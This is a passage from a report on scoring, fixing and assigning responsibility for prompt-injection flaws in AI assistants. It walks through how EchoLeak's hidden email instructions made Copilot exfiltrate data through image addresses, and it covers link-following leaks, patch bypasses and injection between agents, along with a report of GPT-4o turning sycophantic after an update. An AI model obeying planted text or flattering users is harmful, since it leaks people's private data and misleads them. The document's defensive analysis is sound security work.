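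A network attack that exposes all of a system's data and needs no privileges or user action has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. If the attack's complexity is low, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, and the score is 7.5. If the complexity is high, the exploitability drops to 2.22 and the score to 5.9. This lowers the severity band from High to Medium, and some organisations set their repair deadlines by the band.

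Prompt injection makes this choice difficult because it works only some of the time, and the scorer must choose high or low whatever the success rate. Version 3.1 rates complexity as high when an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and low when the attacker can expect repeated success. A 3% success rate seems to fit the high rating, but sending 20 invitations takes almost no effort and would give the attacker about a 46% chance of at least one success under the assumptions used earlier.

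GitLab's flaw has a score of 6.4, with the complexity set to high. A customer who read only the score would miss CISA's assessment in the same record, which uses a different method called SSVC. This method helps decide how urgently to act, based on factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. CISA rated the GitLab flaw's technical impact as "total", recorded no exploitation, and judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack.

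CVSS 4.0 handles chance somewhat better. It has a separate metric for attacks that depend on conditions in the target, including those that may need several attempts. It also distinguishes a user who only does something routine from one who has to be tricked into an unusual step. But changing versions can change how flaws rank against each other. Under version 3.1, the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw scores 6.3 and the REMS flaw 4.3, but under 4.0 both score 5.3. DeepSeek-Reasonix's record also includes a score of 7.5 under version 2.0, which had no separate metric for user interaction.

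### EchoLeak, scored twice

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal material and follow the instructions. Its answer would contain an image address with the internal data in it, and the browser would send the data out when it loaded the image. This is the first of Thacker's three leaks. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

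Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, which is Critical, while NIST's database scored it 7.5. Both treated it as a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity and a change of scope, which together account for the whole 1.8-point difference. A change of scope means that a flaw in one component damages something under a different authority, and CVSS 3.1 then weights the impact differently and multiplies the total by 1.08.

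Microsoft and NIST also both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, which is debatable. Nobody had to click on a link or even open the email, and the press called it a "zero-click" attack, but someone did have to ask Copilot a question. Counting that as user interaction would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5. That gives four defensible scores for one well-documented flaw, ranging from 6.5 to 9.3, and none of them accounts for how often the attack succeeds.

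### Scoring methods made for AI

OWASP's proposal, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), starts from CVSS and adds a second score for the features that make an agent riskier. Its 2025 draft rated ten such features, including autonomy, use of tools, persistent memory and unpredictability, then averaged the total with the CVSS score and applied a further multiplier. The ratings prompt scorers to consider factors that CVSS leaves out, but averaging can produce a number lower than the CVSS score. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.2 in an agent that rates 5.0 gets an average of 6.6. An AIVSS score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other AIVSS scores. Several of the ratings also describe the product more than the flaw, so two very different bugs in one assistant would share them.

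Microsoft rates the severity of vulnerabilities in AI systems using classes such as Critical and Important rather than decimal scores, and bases the class on what the attacker achieves. Its classification separates manipulation of a model's answers, manipulation of the model itself (for instance by poisoning) and disclosure of information through what a model reveals. A prompt injection that takes another user's data or acts in that user's name is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the attack needs some interaction.

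This is close to judging by outcome, and a triage team can apply it quickly. But it was designed for one company's products, and the boundary between its top two classes depends on the same uncertain question of what counts as interaction. Neither method includes a numerical success rate, but a company can record one separately, with the number of attempts and a description of the attacker.

### Fewer scores from NIST

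Customers used to be able to rely on a second opinion. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the entries in the CVE catalogue. It used to aim to analyse every CVE. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 15, 2026, NIST has automatically analysed only those that meet one of three criteria, which The Hacker News (2026) listed:

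- The flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.
- It affects software that the US federal government uses.
- It affects critical software as defined in Executive Order 14028.

NIST aims to analyse flaws in CISA's catalogue within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It keeps other CVEs in the database but labels them "Not Scheduled" and does not automatically add a score or product list. NIST also applied this label to entries published before March 1, 2026 that it had not yet analysed. It no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has supplied one. For a new flaw like EchoLeak, a customer might see only the supplier's score.

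The supplier gave EchoLeak the higher score, so suppliers' ratings aren't necessarily lenient. The missing product lists may do more damage, because scanning tools use them to identify customers with a vulnerable product. Scanners' coverage of AI products was also patchy. Expel checked whether three major scanners had identifiers for the three Claude flaws it considered most urgent, and found them in four of the nine combinations (44%).

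A severity score also leaves out how likely an attack is. At the CVE Program's July forum, Ray Carney of Tenable said that a CVE identifies a flaw but doesn't set its priority. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the AI-related CVEs it tracked, or about 50. It counted published demonstrations and predicted likelihood as evidence, as well as real attacks, so the share that criminals have used may be smaller, though unnoticed attacks would raise it.

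### Scoring the office assistant

The software company should treat the leak as a vulnerability in the assistant because a stranger can exploit it to obtain confidential documents and the company can change the harness. It should also seek a CVE, even though the assistant runs on the company's own servers. The CVE rules recommend one when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the supplier need to assess their risk, and each customer will want to check whether any documents have already leaked.

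The score depends on the choices that divided the scorers of EchoLeak:

| How the company reads the flaw | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|
| Documents leak, and no user interaction counts | 7.5 |
| The employee's question counts as user interaction | 6.5 |
| Chance counts as high complexity | 5.9 |
| Both count | 5.3 |
| Documents leak, mail goes out in the employee's name, and scope changes | 9.3 |
| The same, and the employee's question counts | 8.2 |

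The last reading, 8.2, fits the facts best. User interaction is required because nothing happens until an employee asks about the calendar. The flaw is in the assistant, but it damages mail and documents controlled by the firm's own systems. A message sent in the employee's name is a small loss of integrity. Complexity should be rated low because an attacker can resend invitations freely and practise on a purchased copy. The company should publish the individual judgements along with the total score, and add that six of 200 attempts succeeded. In Microsoft's classes, the flaw would be Critical or Important, depending again on whether the employee's question counts as user interaction.

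The damage to a particular customer depends on what the assistant can open. The firm with 500 staff might have connected it to every shared folder, including payroll, while another customer lets it read only calendars. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for such differences, and the firm has to fill them in itself because the software company doesn't know what is in the folders.

CVSS doesn't work for the assistant's other flaw, sending confidential minutes to the wrong person. There is no attacker, so attack complexity and privileges don't apply. The company can instead estimate how often the error happens and how much damage each one does. At the earlier example's rate of one error in 10,000 emails, the assistant would misdirect about 26 emails a year. Most would be trivial, but together they could easily do more harm than an injection that no criminal ever tries.

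## Fixing, containing or accepting a vulnerability

The software company now has a documented leak in the office assistant, with a severity score of 8.2, and must decide how to respond. Ordinary software is usually fixed with a patch, a small change to the faulty code that leaves everything else as it was. The company can patch its harness this way, but nobody can patch the model so precisely. Much of the work is therefore limiting what a manipulated model can do, and then deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

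### Why a model can't be patched like a program

A model's tendency to obey planted text arises from the same weights that produce everything else the model does. There is no single faulty line of code to correct, so a developer can only train the model further and measure the result. The training may weaken the tendency without removing it, and it may accidentally change other behaviour.

The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Developers put tags around each part to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model processes the tags as more text. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection from the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes an experiment in which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models rely heavily on writing style to tell these parts apart. When the researchers reworded attacks so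 that the style no longer resembled a trusted part of the conversation, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen the same meaning. The models evidently tell speakers apart by a learned habit, which is much weaker than a rule that the software enforces.

### The NCSC's argument

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, is the best-known case for treating prompt injection as a permanent weakness. Its author, David C, is the centre's technical director for platforms research. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detecting injections, training a model to rank instructions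 above data, and marking the data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but with a language model they have to assume it will remain and limit the harm. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an invitation has no right to search the firm's documents, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them after reading the invitation. He adds that a system that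 can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

David C's argument is about current models, and he says "may" throughout. Falling attack success rates, such as those in Anthropic's browser tests, don't refute it, because he accepts that developers can make attacks harder. Answering it would require a boundary that holds even when the model is fooled. Researchers have built such boundaries outside the model, and David C recommends two of the early papers on them.

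### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination of features that makes data theft possible, and the office assistant has all three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, the private data to have something to steal, and the external communication to receive it.

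Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email bot much like the office assistant. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. For a firm that deals with clients, only the last option is likely to be useful.

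Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it combined untrusted input with the power to change things. Such an agent can do damage even without private data, for instance by posting an attacker's message under the company's name. Meta's article says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes and isn't a substitute for giving each agent as few privileges as possible. The rule works best as a minimum requirement for considering a design further.

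### Removing a capability or restricting it

The most dependable fixes work no matter how the model behaves. If the assistant has no function for sending mail, planted text can't make it send any.

Willison describes how Anthropic used this approach on a tool that lets Claude open web pages. The tool accepted addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could use those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which removed a useful way for Claude to move from one page to the next.

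OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing network requests, which an attacker would need to receive stolen data. Text planted by an attacker can still distort ChatGPT's answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says the mode reduces functionality and that this tradeoff is worthwhile mainly for people at higher risk. Willison approves of the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

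Removing one capability achieves little if an attacker can do the same thing with another. A company could stop its assistant from sending mail and still lose documents through an image address, as in EchoLeak.

Restricting permissions keeps the capability but narrows it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The office assistant's mail credential, for example, probably lets it email anyone. The harness could limit recipients to colleagues and existing clients, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and employees would complain whenever it was out of date.

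Such limits fail when an approved item can do more than its approver realised. Willison records two cases from January 2026. The email assistant Superhuman AI could load images from a Google address that also accepted form submissions, so an attacker could collect data there. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could also have an account.

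Separate permissions can also fail when the systems that hold them share resources. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort bug reports and gave it no credentials for publishing software. But the agent shared stored files with the process that had those credentials, and an attacker used the shared files to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

### Asking a person to approve

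Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a separate test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

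Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the results would have to be very inaccurate for routine approval to be a strong control.

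People make better approval decisions when they have fewer to make and understand each one. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A question about sending a named document to an unfamiliar address is also easier to judge than a line of code. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that checking a draft is much harder through a voice interface.

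### Keeping instructions apart from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the model can't use them either |
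| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual model | One model plans, while another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Alter the text that the second model produces |
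| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes data between them | Alter the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system discards the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, before the system discards it |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual model with a written program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for it. A second model extracts whatever the program needs from emails or web pages. The planning model never reads these, so text in them can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before any tool acts, the software checks the labels against the developer's policies.

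*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in its formal model of an agent, changing data labelled untrusted cannot change any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee is far stronger than a low attack success rate, but it applies only to values that test as trusted. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt injection couldn't alter an email's subject or body, but the recipient's address came from the untrusted message and kept its untrusted label. Somebody still has to write a policy on whether the agent may use such an address.

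The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, each with its own CaMeL protection. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction planted in the database made it email private data to an outsider. The paper proposes sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeping the labels attached.

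They tested the remedy with five models and 949 attacks on each:

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

Protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. The agents completed fewer tasks partly because the planning model has to write its program before seeing what the data looks like, while an ordinary agent can look at the data first and adapt.

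The attack results are less informative about the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so the test couldn't show how much security CaMeL added. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore have to judge CaMeL's security benefit from the design and its proof, though it could measure the loss of usefulness straight away.

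### Filtering and retraining

A company can cheaply add filters on incoming text and outgoing actions without redesigning the product. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can keep rewording an instruction. More sophisticated defences have also done badly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, including filters and specially trained models, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

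Developers can improve a filter, though it usually then misses some attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode and gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

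A filter can also block a repair. Willison reports that in some runs of wunderwuzzi's attack on Claude Code, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Retraining changes the model itself, so every product built on it may benefit. The office assistant's maker can't retrain the model because it only rents access to it. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) likewise says that StruQ, a defence that trains a model to obey only one of two input channels, may be impractical for anyone using a closed model through an API. The assistant's maker can ask the model developer for an improvement and test the next version when it arrives, but it needs other protection in the meantime.

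### Patches that moved the problem

The harness is ordinary code, so its makers can patch it, but even a series of correct patches may leave the underlying mistake in place. In 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own public projects. He found ways for a stranger's text to gain access to secrets or be treated as trusted in a later stage of the work.

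According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, the injection only delivered the attack, and the vulnerability lay in how the harness decided what to trust. The harness might approve a command because it only read data, then post the output publicly by default. Each decision was reasonable by itself, but together they published a secret.

Meged reported several such findings to Anthropic. Each time, Anthropic fixed the specific vulnerability and paid him a bounty, and he then examined the patch and found another way around it. He doesn't call the fixes careless, but he argues that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages a company to treat each one as resolved, while the harness keeps relying on an earlier decision in a setting where it no longer holds.

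Google went further, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). It gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and changed how its agent determines what to trust when running unsupervised. OpenAI tightened its workflows and advised developers in its documentation not to trust a file of standing instructions that the agent could alter.

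Meged's firm does automated security testing, and much of this account comes from him. But the three companies did change their products, and Peters-Gill and colleagues independently found a similar mistake, in which text that one agent had treated as untrusted became trusted when it passed to another. Meged proposes checking trust again wherever a later stage uses something. In the office assistant, searching the documents may be harmless, so the harness should make its decision when the assistant is about to email the results out.

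### An update that made a model worse

An update meant to improve a model can introduce a flaw without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for mental health and emotional reliance.

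Retraining can alter behaviour that nobody set out to change, as when an update made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

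Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. User ratings were an especially poor check for sycophancy, because people may well approve of a model that agrees with them.

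OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the metrics look good.

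OpenAI could roll back because it ran the service itself and still had a version it considered acceptable. The office assistant's maker can return to an older model only if the model developer still offers it. Doing so would also bring back any flaws fixed in the newer model. Going from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, for example, would mean accepting the higher browser attack rate again.

If no acceptable version exists, the company's remaining option is to withdraw the product or feature. This stops new harm through its own service, but customers lose everything they used the product or feature for, and some employees may turn to other AI tools that nobody has checked. Withdrawal also works poorly for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since the developer can't delete their copies.

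### Fixing the office assistant

The quickest fix would be to ask the employee to approve any mail to an outside address. If employees refused 13.6% of planted requests, as the testers did in Anthropic's study, the success rate per invitation would fall from 3% to about 2.6% (3% × 0.864). An attacker with 20 independent tries would still have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 46% before. Employees might spot a strange address more often than the testers spotted a strange command, but the company shouldn't depend on it.

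A better fix is to make the assistant plan its actions before it reads anything. If an employee asks what is on their calendar today, the assistant plans to read the calendar and answer. The harness then blocks any other action until the employee makes a new request. Hidden text in an invitation may still corrupt the answer, but it can't make the assistant search documents or send an email.

Some requests need more protection than this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an employee who asks an assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants. The plan includes both searching and sending, so hidden text could make the assistant find and send additional documents. The company could limit the search to folders the employee selects, remove invisible characters and ask for approval. The harness should generate the approval screen so that it shows the actual recipient and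 attachments instead of the model's description of them.

The firm with 500 staff can reduce the damage further by disconnecting the payroll folder. None of this stops the assistant from sending minutes to a client whose name resembles a colleague's, because the employee asked it to send them. The harness could mitigate that flaw by showing the full address whenever two contacts have similar names.

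The testers then write 300 new invitations and emails, covering both kinds of request, and none of them gets a document out of the firm. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of succeeding at least once.

The 18% is an upper limit for attacks like those in the test. The company can partly improve on it if the fix is a fixed rule in the harness, because programmers can read the code and check that every route to the mail function passes through the rule. They can't check a filter or an employee's attention this way, so for those the company has to rely mostly on the test results.

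Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. All of them failed, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.05% per attempt. More failed attempts would lower that limit without showing how a better attacker would do. Willison still advised against using such a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

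### Accepting the risk that remains

David C writes that the people who own the risk need to know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can remove. The engineer who wrote the fix shouldn't be the one to accept the remaining risk, because they have an interest in calling the problem solved. At the software company, that decision belongs to an executive with the authority to delay or withdraw the assistant. The executive can accept the risk only for the company, not for the customers whose documents are at risk.

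The firm with 500 staff therefore needs to decide for itself, through a manager who is responsible for those documents and can switch the assistant off. The manager needs the software company's test results to decide sensibly. Employees who click "approve" haven't accepted the risk for the firm, because they see one message at a time and don't know the success rate. Who pays for further fixes is for the companies to settle separately.

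Whoever accepts the risk should leave a record that a successor could use to reconsider the decision. For the software company, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Planted text can add documents to an outgoing reply |
| Versions tested | Model, system prompt, connector and harness |
| Protection | Plan fixed before reading; limited folders; approval for outside recipients |
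| Evidence | No successes in 300 attempts by the company's own testers; up to 1% per attempt, or 18% over 20 tries |
| Possible damage | Loss of any document in the folders selected for the reply |
| Stronger option rejected | No mail to outside addresses, because customers need replies to clients |
| Warning signs | Blocked actions; repeated messages from one stranger |
| Accepted by | Name, position and date |
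| Expires | After six months, or when the model, tools or permissions change |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A confirmed leak, or a published attack that works on the assistant |

The warning signs matter because an attacker usually has to refine an attack through failed attempts. David C advises logging failed tool calls, since they may reveal an attempt before one succeeds. The expiry date keeps a decision about one version of the assistant from applying unnoticed to the next, which may have a different model and more permissions. The firm's own record would also list the folders it has connected. If the firm's manager won't sign, the firm should turn off outside mail or stop using the assistant until the software company offers something safer.

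## Deciding who in the supply chain must act

The software company fixed the office assistant's leak by changing its harness, but the model developer, the connector's maker and the firm with 500 staff could each have helped. The leak will continue if each organisation waits for the others to act, but if they all act, customers may pay several times for much the same protection.

People who argue about such cases usually say that the fix belongs to whoever caused the flaw, can change its cause, knows about it, can prevent the harm most cheaply, or profits from the product. For the office assistant, these five principles point to different organisations.

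### Five principles and how they conflict

The leak is hard to blame on one party because several decisions caused it together. The model followed a stranger's text, the connector left out the sender, the harness sent mail without asking, and the firm connected its confidential folders. Changing any one of these might have stopped the attack. Blame is a better guide to who must act when one party has broken a clear rule, for example by leaving a password in published code. Even then, the guilty party may not help fix the problem. The attackers who put malware into LiteLLM were entirely to blame, but somebody else had to quarantine the package.

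Assigning the fix to whoever can change the cause gives the job to someone able to do it, but that party often has only partial control. The model developer can make the model more resistant to attack but not immune, and the software company can block an email but can't stop the model from trying to send it. A supplier can also give up control on purpose by adding a setting and treating the result as the customer's choice, which gives customers who never open the settings page a duty they don't know about.

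Responsibility also depends on knowledge, because nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware and reported it to PyPI, which was the most useful thing it could do. Someone who knows about a flaw can reasonably be expected to warn others, but knowledge alone is a poor reason to expect them to repair it. It is fairer to judge a company by what a company in its position should have found than by what it knew, because otherwise it could avoid responsibility by never testing its product.

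The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the burden of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The firm can switch off outside mail in a few minutes, which costs less than any engineering work. But this protects only one firm, and its staff lose a feature they use. One change to the harness protects every customer, so which fix costs least depends on how many people you count.

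Profit seems a fair basis for deciding who pays. The model developer earns money each time the assistant calls its model, the software company earns it from subscriptions, and the deploying firm profits from the staff time it saves. The volunteers behind the agent framework may earn nothing, even if thousands of companies rely on their code. But earning money from a product doesn't give a company the access it needs to repair it.

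The principles conflict less if each is used to answer a different question. Whoever can stop the harm soonest should contain it, whoever knows about the vulnerability should tell the others, and those who profit should help to pay. Whoever can change the cause at the lowest total cost should make the lasting repair, though identifying that party takes some calculation.

### What an upstream fix costs

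Suppose 10,000 companies build products on one open-source component with a default setting that is easy to misuse. The component's maintainers, who are upstream of these companies, could make the default safe for $500,000. Otherwise, each company would have to spend $200 checking its own product, a total of $2 million. On these invented figures, the upstream fix costs a quarter as much.

Some of the companies will never act. If 10% of them don't, the others spend $1.8 million and 1,000 products remain exposed. If each of those products has a 1% chance of a breach costing $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per product, or $1 million in all.

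The upstream change can also harm some companies, which may have good reasons to rely on the old default. If 2,000 of them must each spend $1,000 reworking their products, the change costs another $2 million.

| Cost | Fix upstream | Fix downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Making the change | $500,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Reworking legitimate uses | $2,000,000 | None |
| Expected breaches in products that nobody fixes | None | $1,000,000 |
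| Total | $2,500,000 | $2,800,000 |

The upstream fix is still slightly cheaper. If the rework cost $1,200 per company, the upstream total would be $2.9 million and the downstream fix would be cheaper. An upstream change also protects only the companies that install the new version. If the 1,000 companies that ignore warnings also ignore updates, their expected losses count toward both totals, and the upstream total rises to $3.5 million.

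The maintainers could avoid most of the rework by making the safe behaviour the default and letting companies switch the old behaviour back on. If the 2,000 affected companies each spent $250 setting the switch and checking their own inputs, and everyone installed the update, the total cost of the upstream fix would fall to $1 million.

These totals don't show who pays. The maintainers may not have $500,000, and spending it would mainly save other people money. The 10,000 companies could cover the cost by contributing $50 each, but somebody would have to collect the money, and each company would be better off if the others paid.

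### Who can make somebody else act

Even when everyone agrees on the best fix, the party that needs it may have no way of getting it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how market structure affects this. It divides the AI supply chain into six roles (infrastructure, data and model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies and users) and lists nine ways harm arises. Three of the nine are new to AI because of its supply chains: scattered responsibility, loss of choice, and growing similarity between products.

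One framework distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each response must be technically, legally and physically achievable, and the necessary parties must agree to it or have no choice.

The researchers then worked through an invented case. A hospital uses one company's model to transcribe doctors' dictation into patient records and another company's model to read the records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription better overall but less accurate for certain medical terms when doctors with some accents say them. The sepsis model becomes less reliable, and several hospitals don't renew their contracts for it. The company that makes the sepsis model has lost customers without changing anything, and may not know that the transcription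 company exists.

Whether the fault is traced and repaired depends partly on the market. A company that owns the whole chain can trace and repair the fault more easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and the hospital can't reject one feature of the bundle. If one company supplies all the models but an independent operator runs the records system, that operator may notice the harmful change and press for a repair. In a competitive market of separate companies, the hospital can easily switch to a different sepsis model, but it may find the cause hardest to trace. The new model may depend on the same transcription, and the hospital may have no way of finding out.

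Hopkins and colleagues deduced these findings from existing datasets, company information and published scholarship, and did no interviews, surveys or fieldwork. Their reasoning still fits the office assistant, which also comes from separate companies. If the firm with 500 staff switched to a rival assistant, it might get the same connector under another name. The software company may also be in a weak position, because Hopkins and colleagues note that large model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility and leave the risk with their customers.

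### Published divisions of responsibility

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and assign duties to named roles. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification (TS 104 223) and later a European standard (EN 304 223) on the code, and both keep the same roles.

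| Role in the Code | Meaning | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model developer and the software company |
| System operator | Embeds or deploys AI in its infrastructure | The firm, and arguably the software company, which runs the service |
| Data custodian | Controls permissions for data and looks after its integrity | The firm, for its mail and files |
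| End-user | Uses the system | The firm's employees |
| Affected entity | Feels the system's effects without necessarily using it | Clients named in the documents |

Much of the Code is about passing on information. When developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. Developers provide security updates where possible, and operators deliver them. Developers should test a major update as if it were a new model and help operators prepare for it, such as by giving them early access. An operator that chooses a poorly documented component must be able to justify the choice in writing.

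These duties mostly fall to whoever has the relevant control and knowledge, which is sensible, but the roles are broad. "Developer" covers both the model developer, which can retrain the model, and the software company, which only rents access to it. The connector's maker may not fit any role, since it supplies ordinary code and doesn't create or adapt an AI system. The Code instead makes developers and operators responsible for securing their own supply chains. That works if the software company can choose another connector, but nobody has a clear duty to improve a component that everyone uses.

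Cloud providers divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. Amazon Web Services calls its own part security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, machines and basic services. It calls the customer's part security "in" the cloud, which covers the data, accounts and settings. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. A customer that rents only computing power is responsible for nearly everything that runs on it. One that buys a finished assistant leaves the platform and application to Microsoft, but remains responsible for how its staff use the assistant and for the data they can reach.

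The cloud models are clearer than the Code about what a particular customer must do. However, each provider writes its own model, so one side may have decided alone how responsibility is "shared". The models also mainly describe two parties, while the office assistant involves five. If the software company rents its servers from one provider and its AI model from another, the firm could read both providers' responsibility models without learning who checks the connector.

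Responsibility can easily end up with whoever has the least say in the contract, such as individual users. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that these users should not bear the whole burden of making AI-written code secure. The argument is even stronger for users of an office assistant, who can't inspect the code at all.

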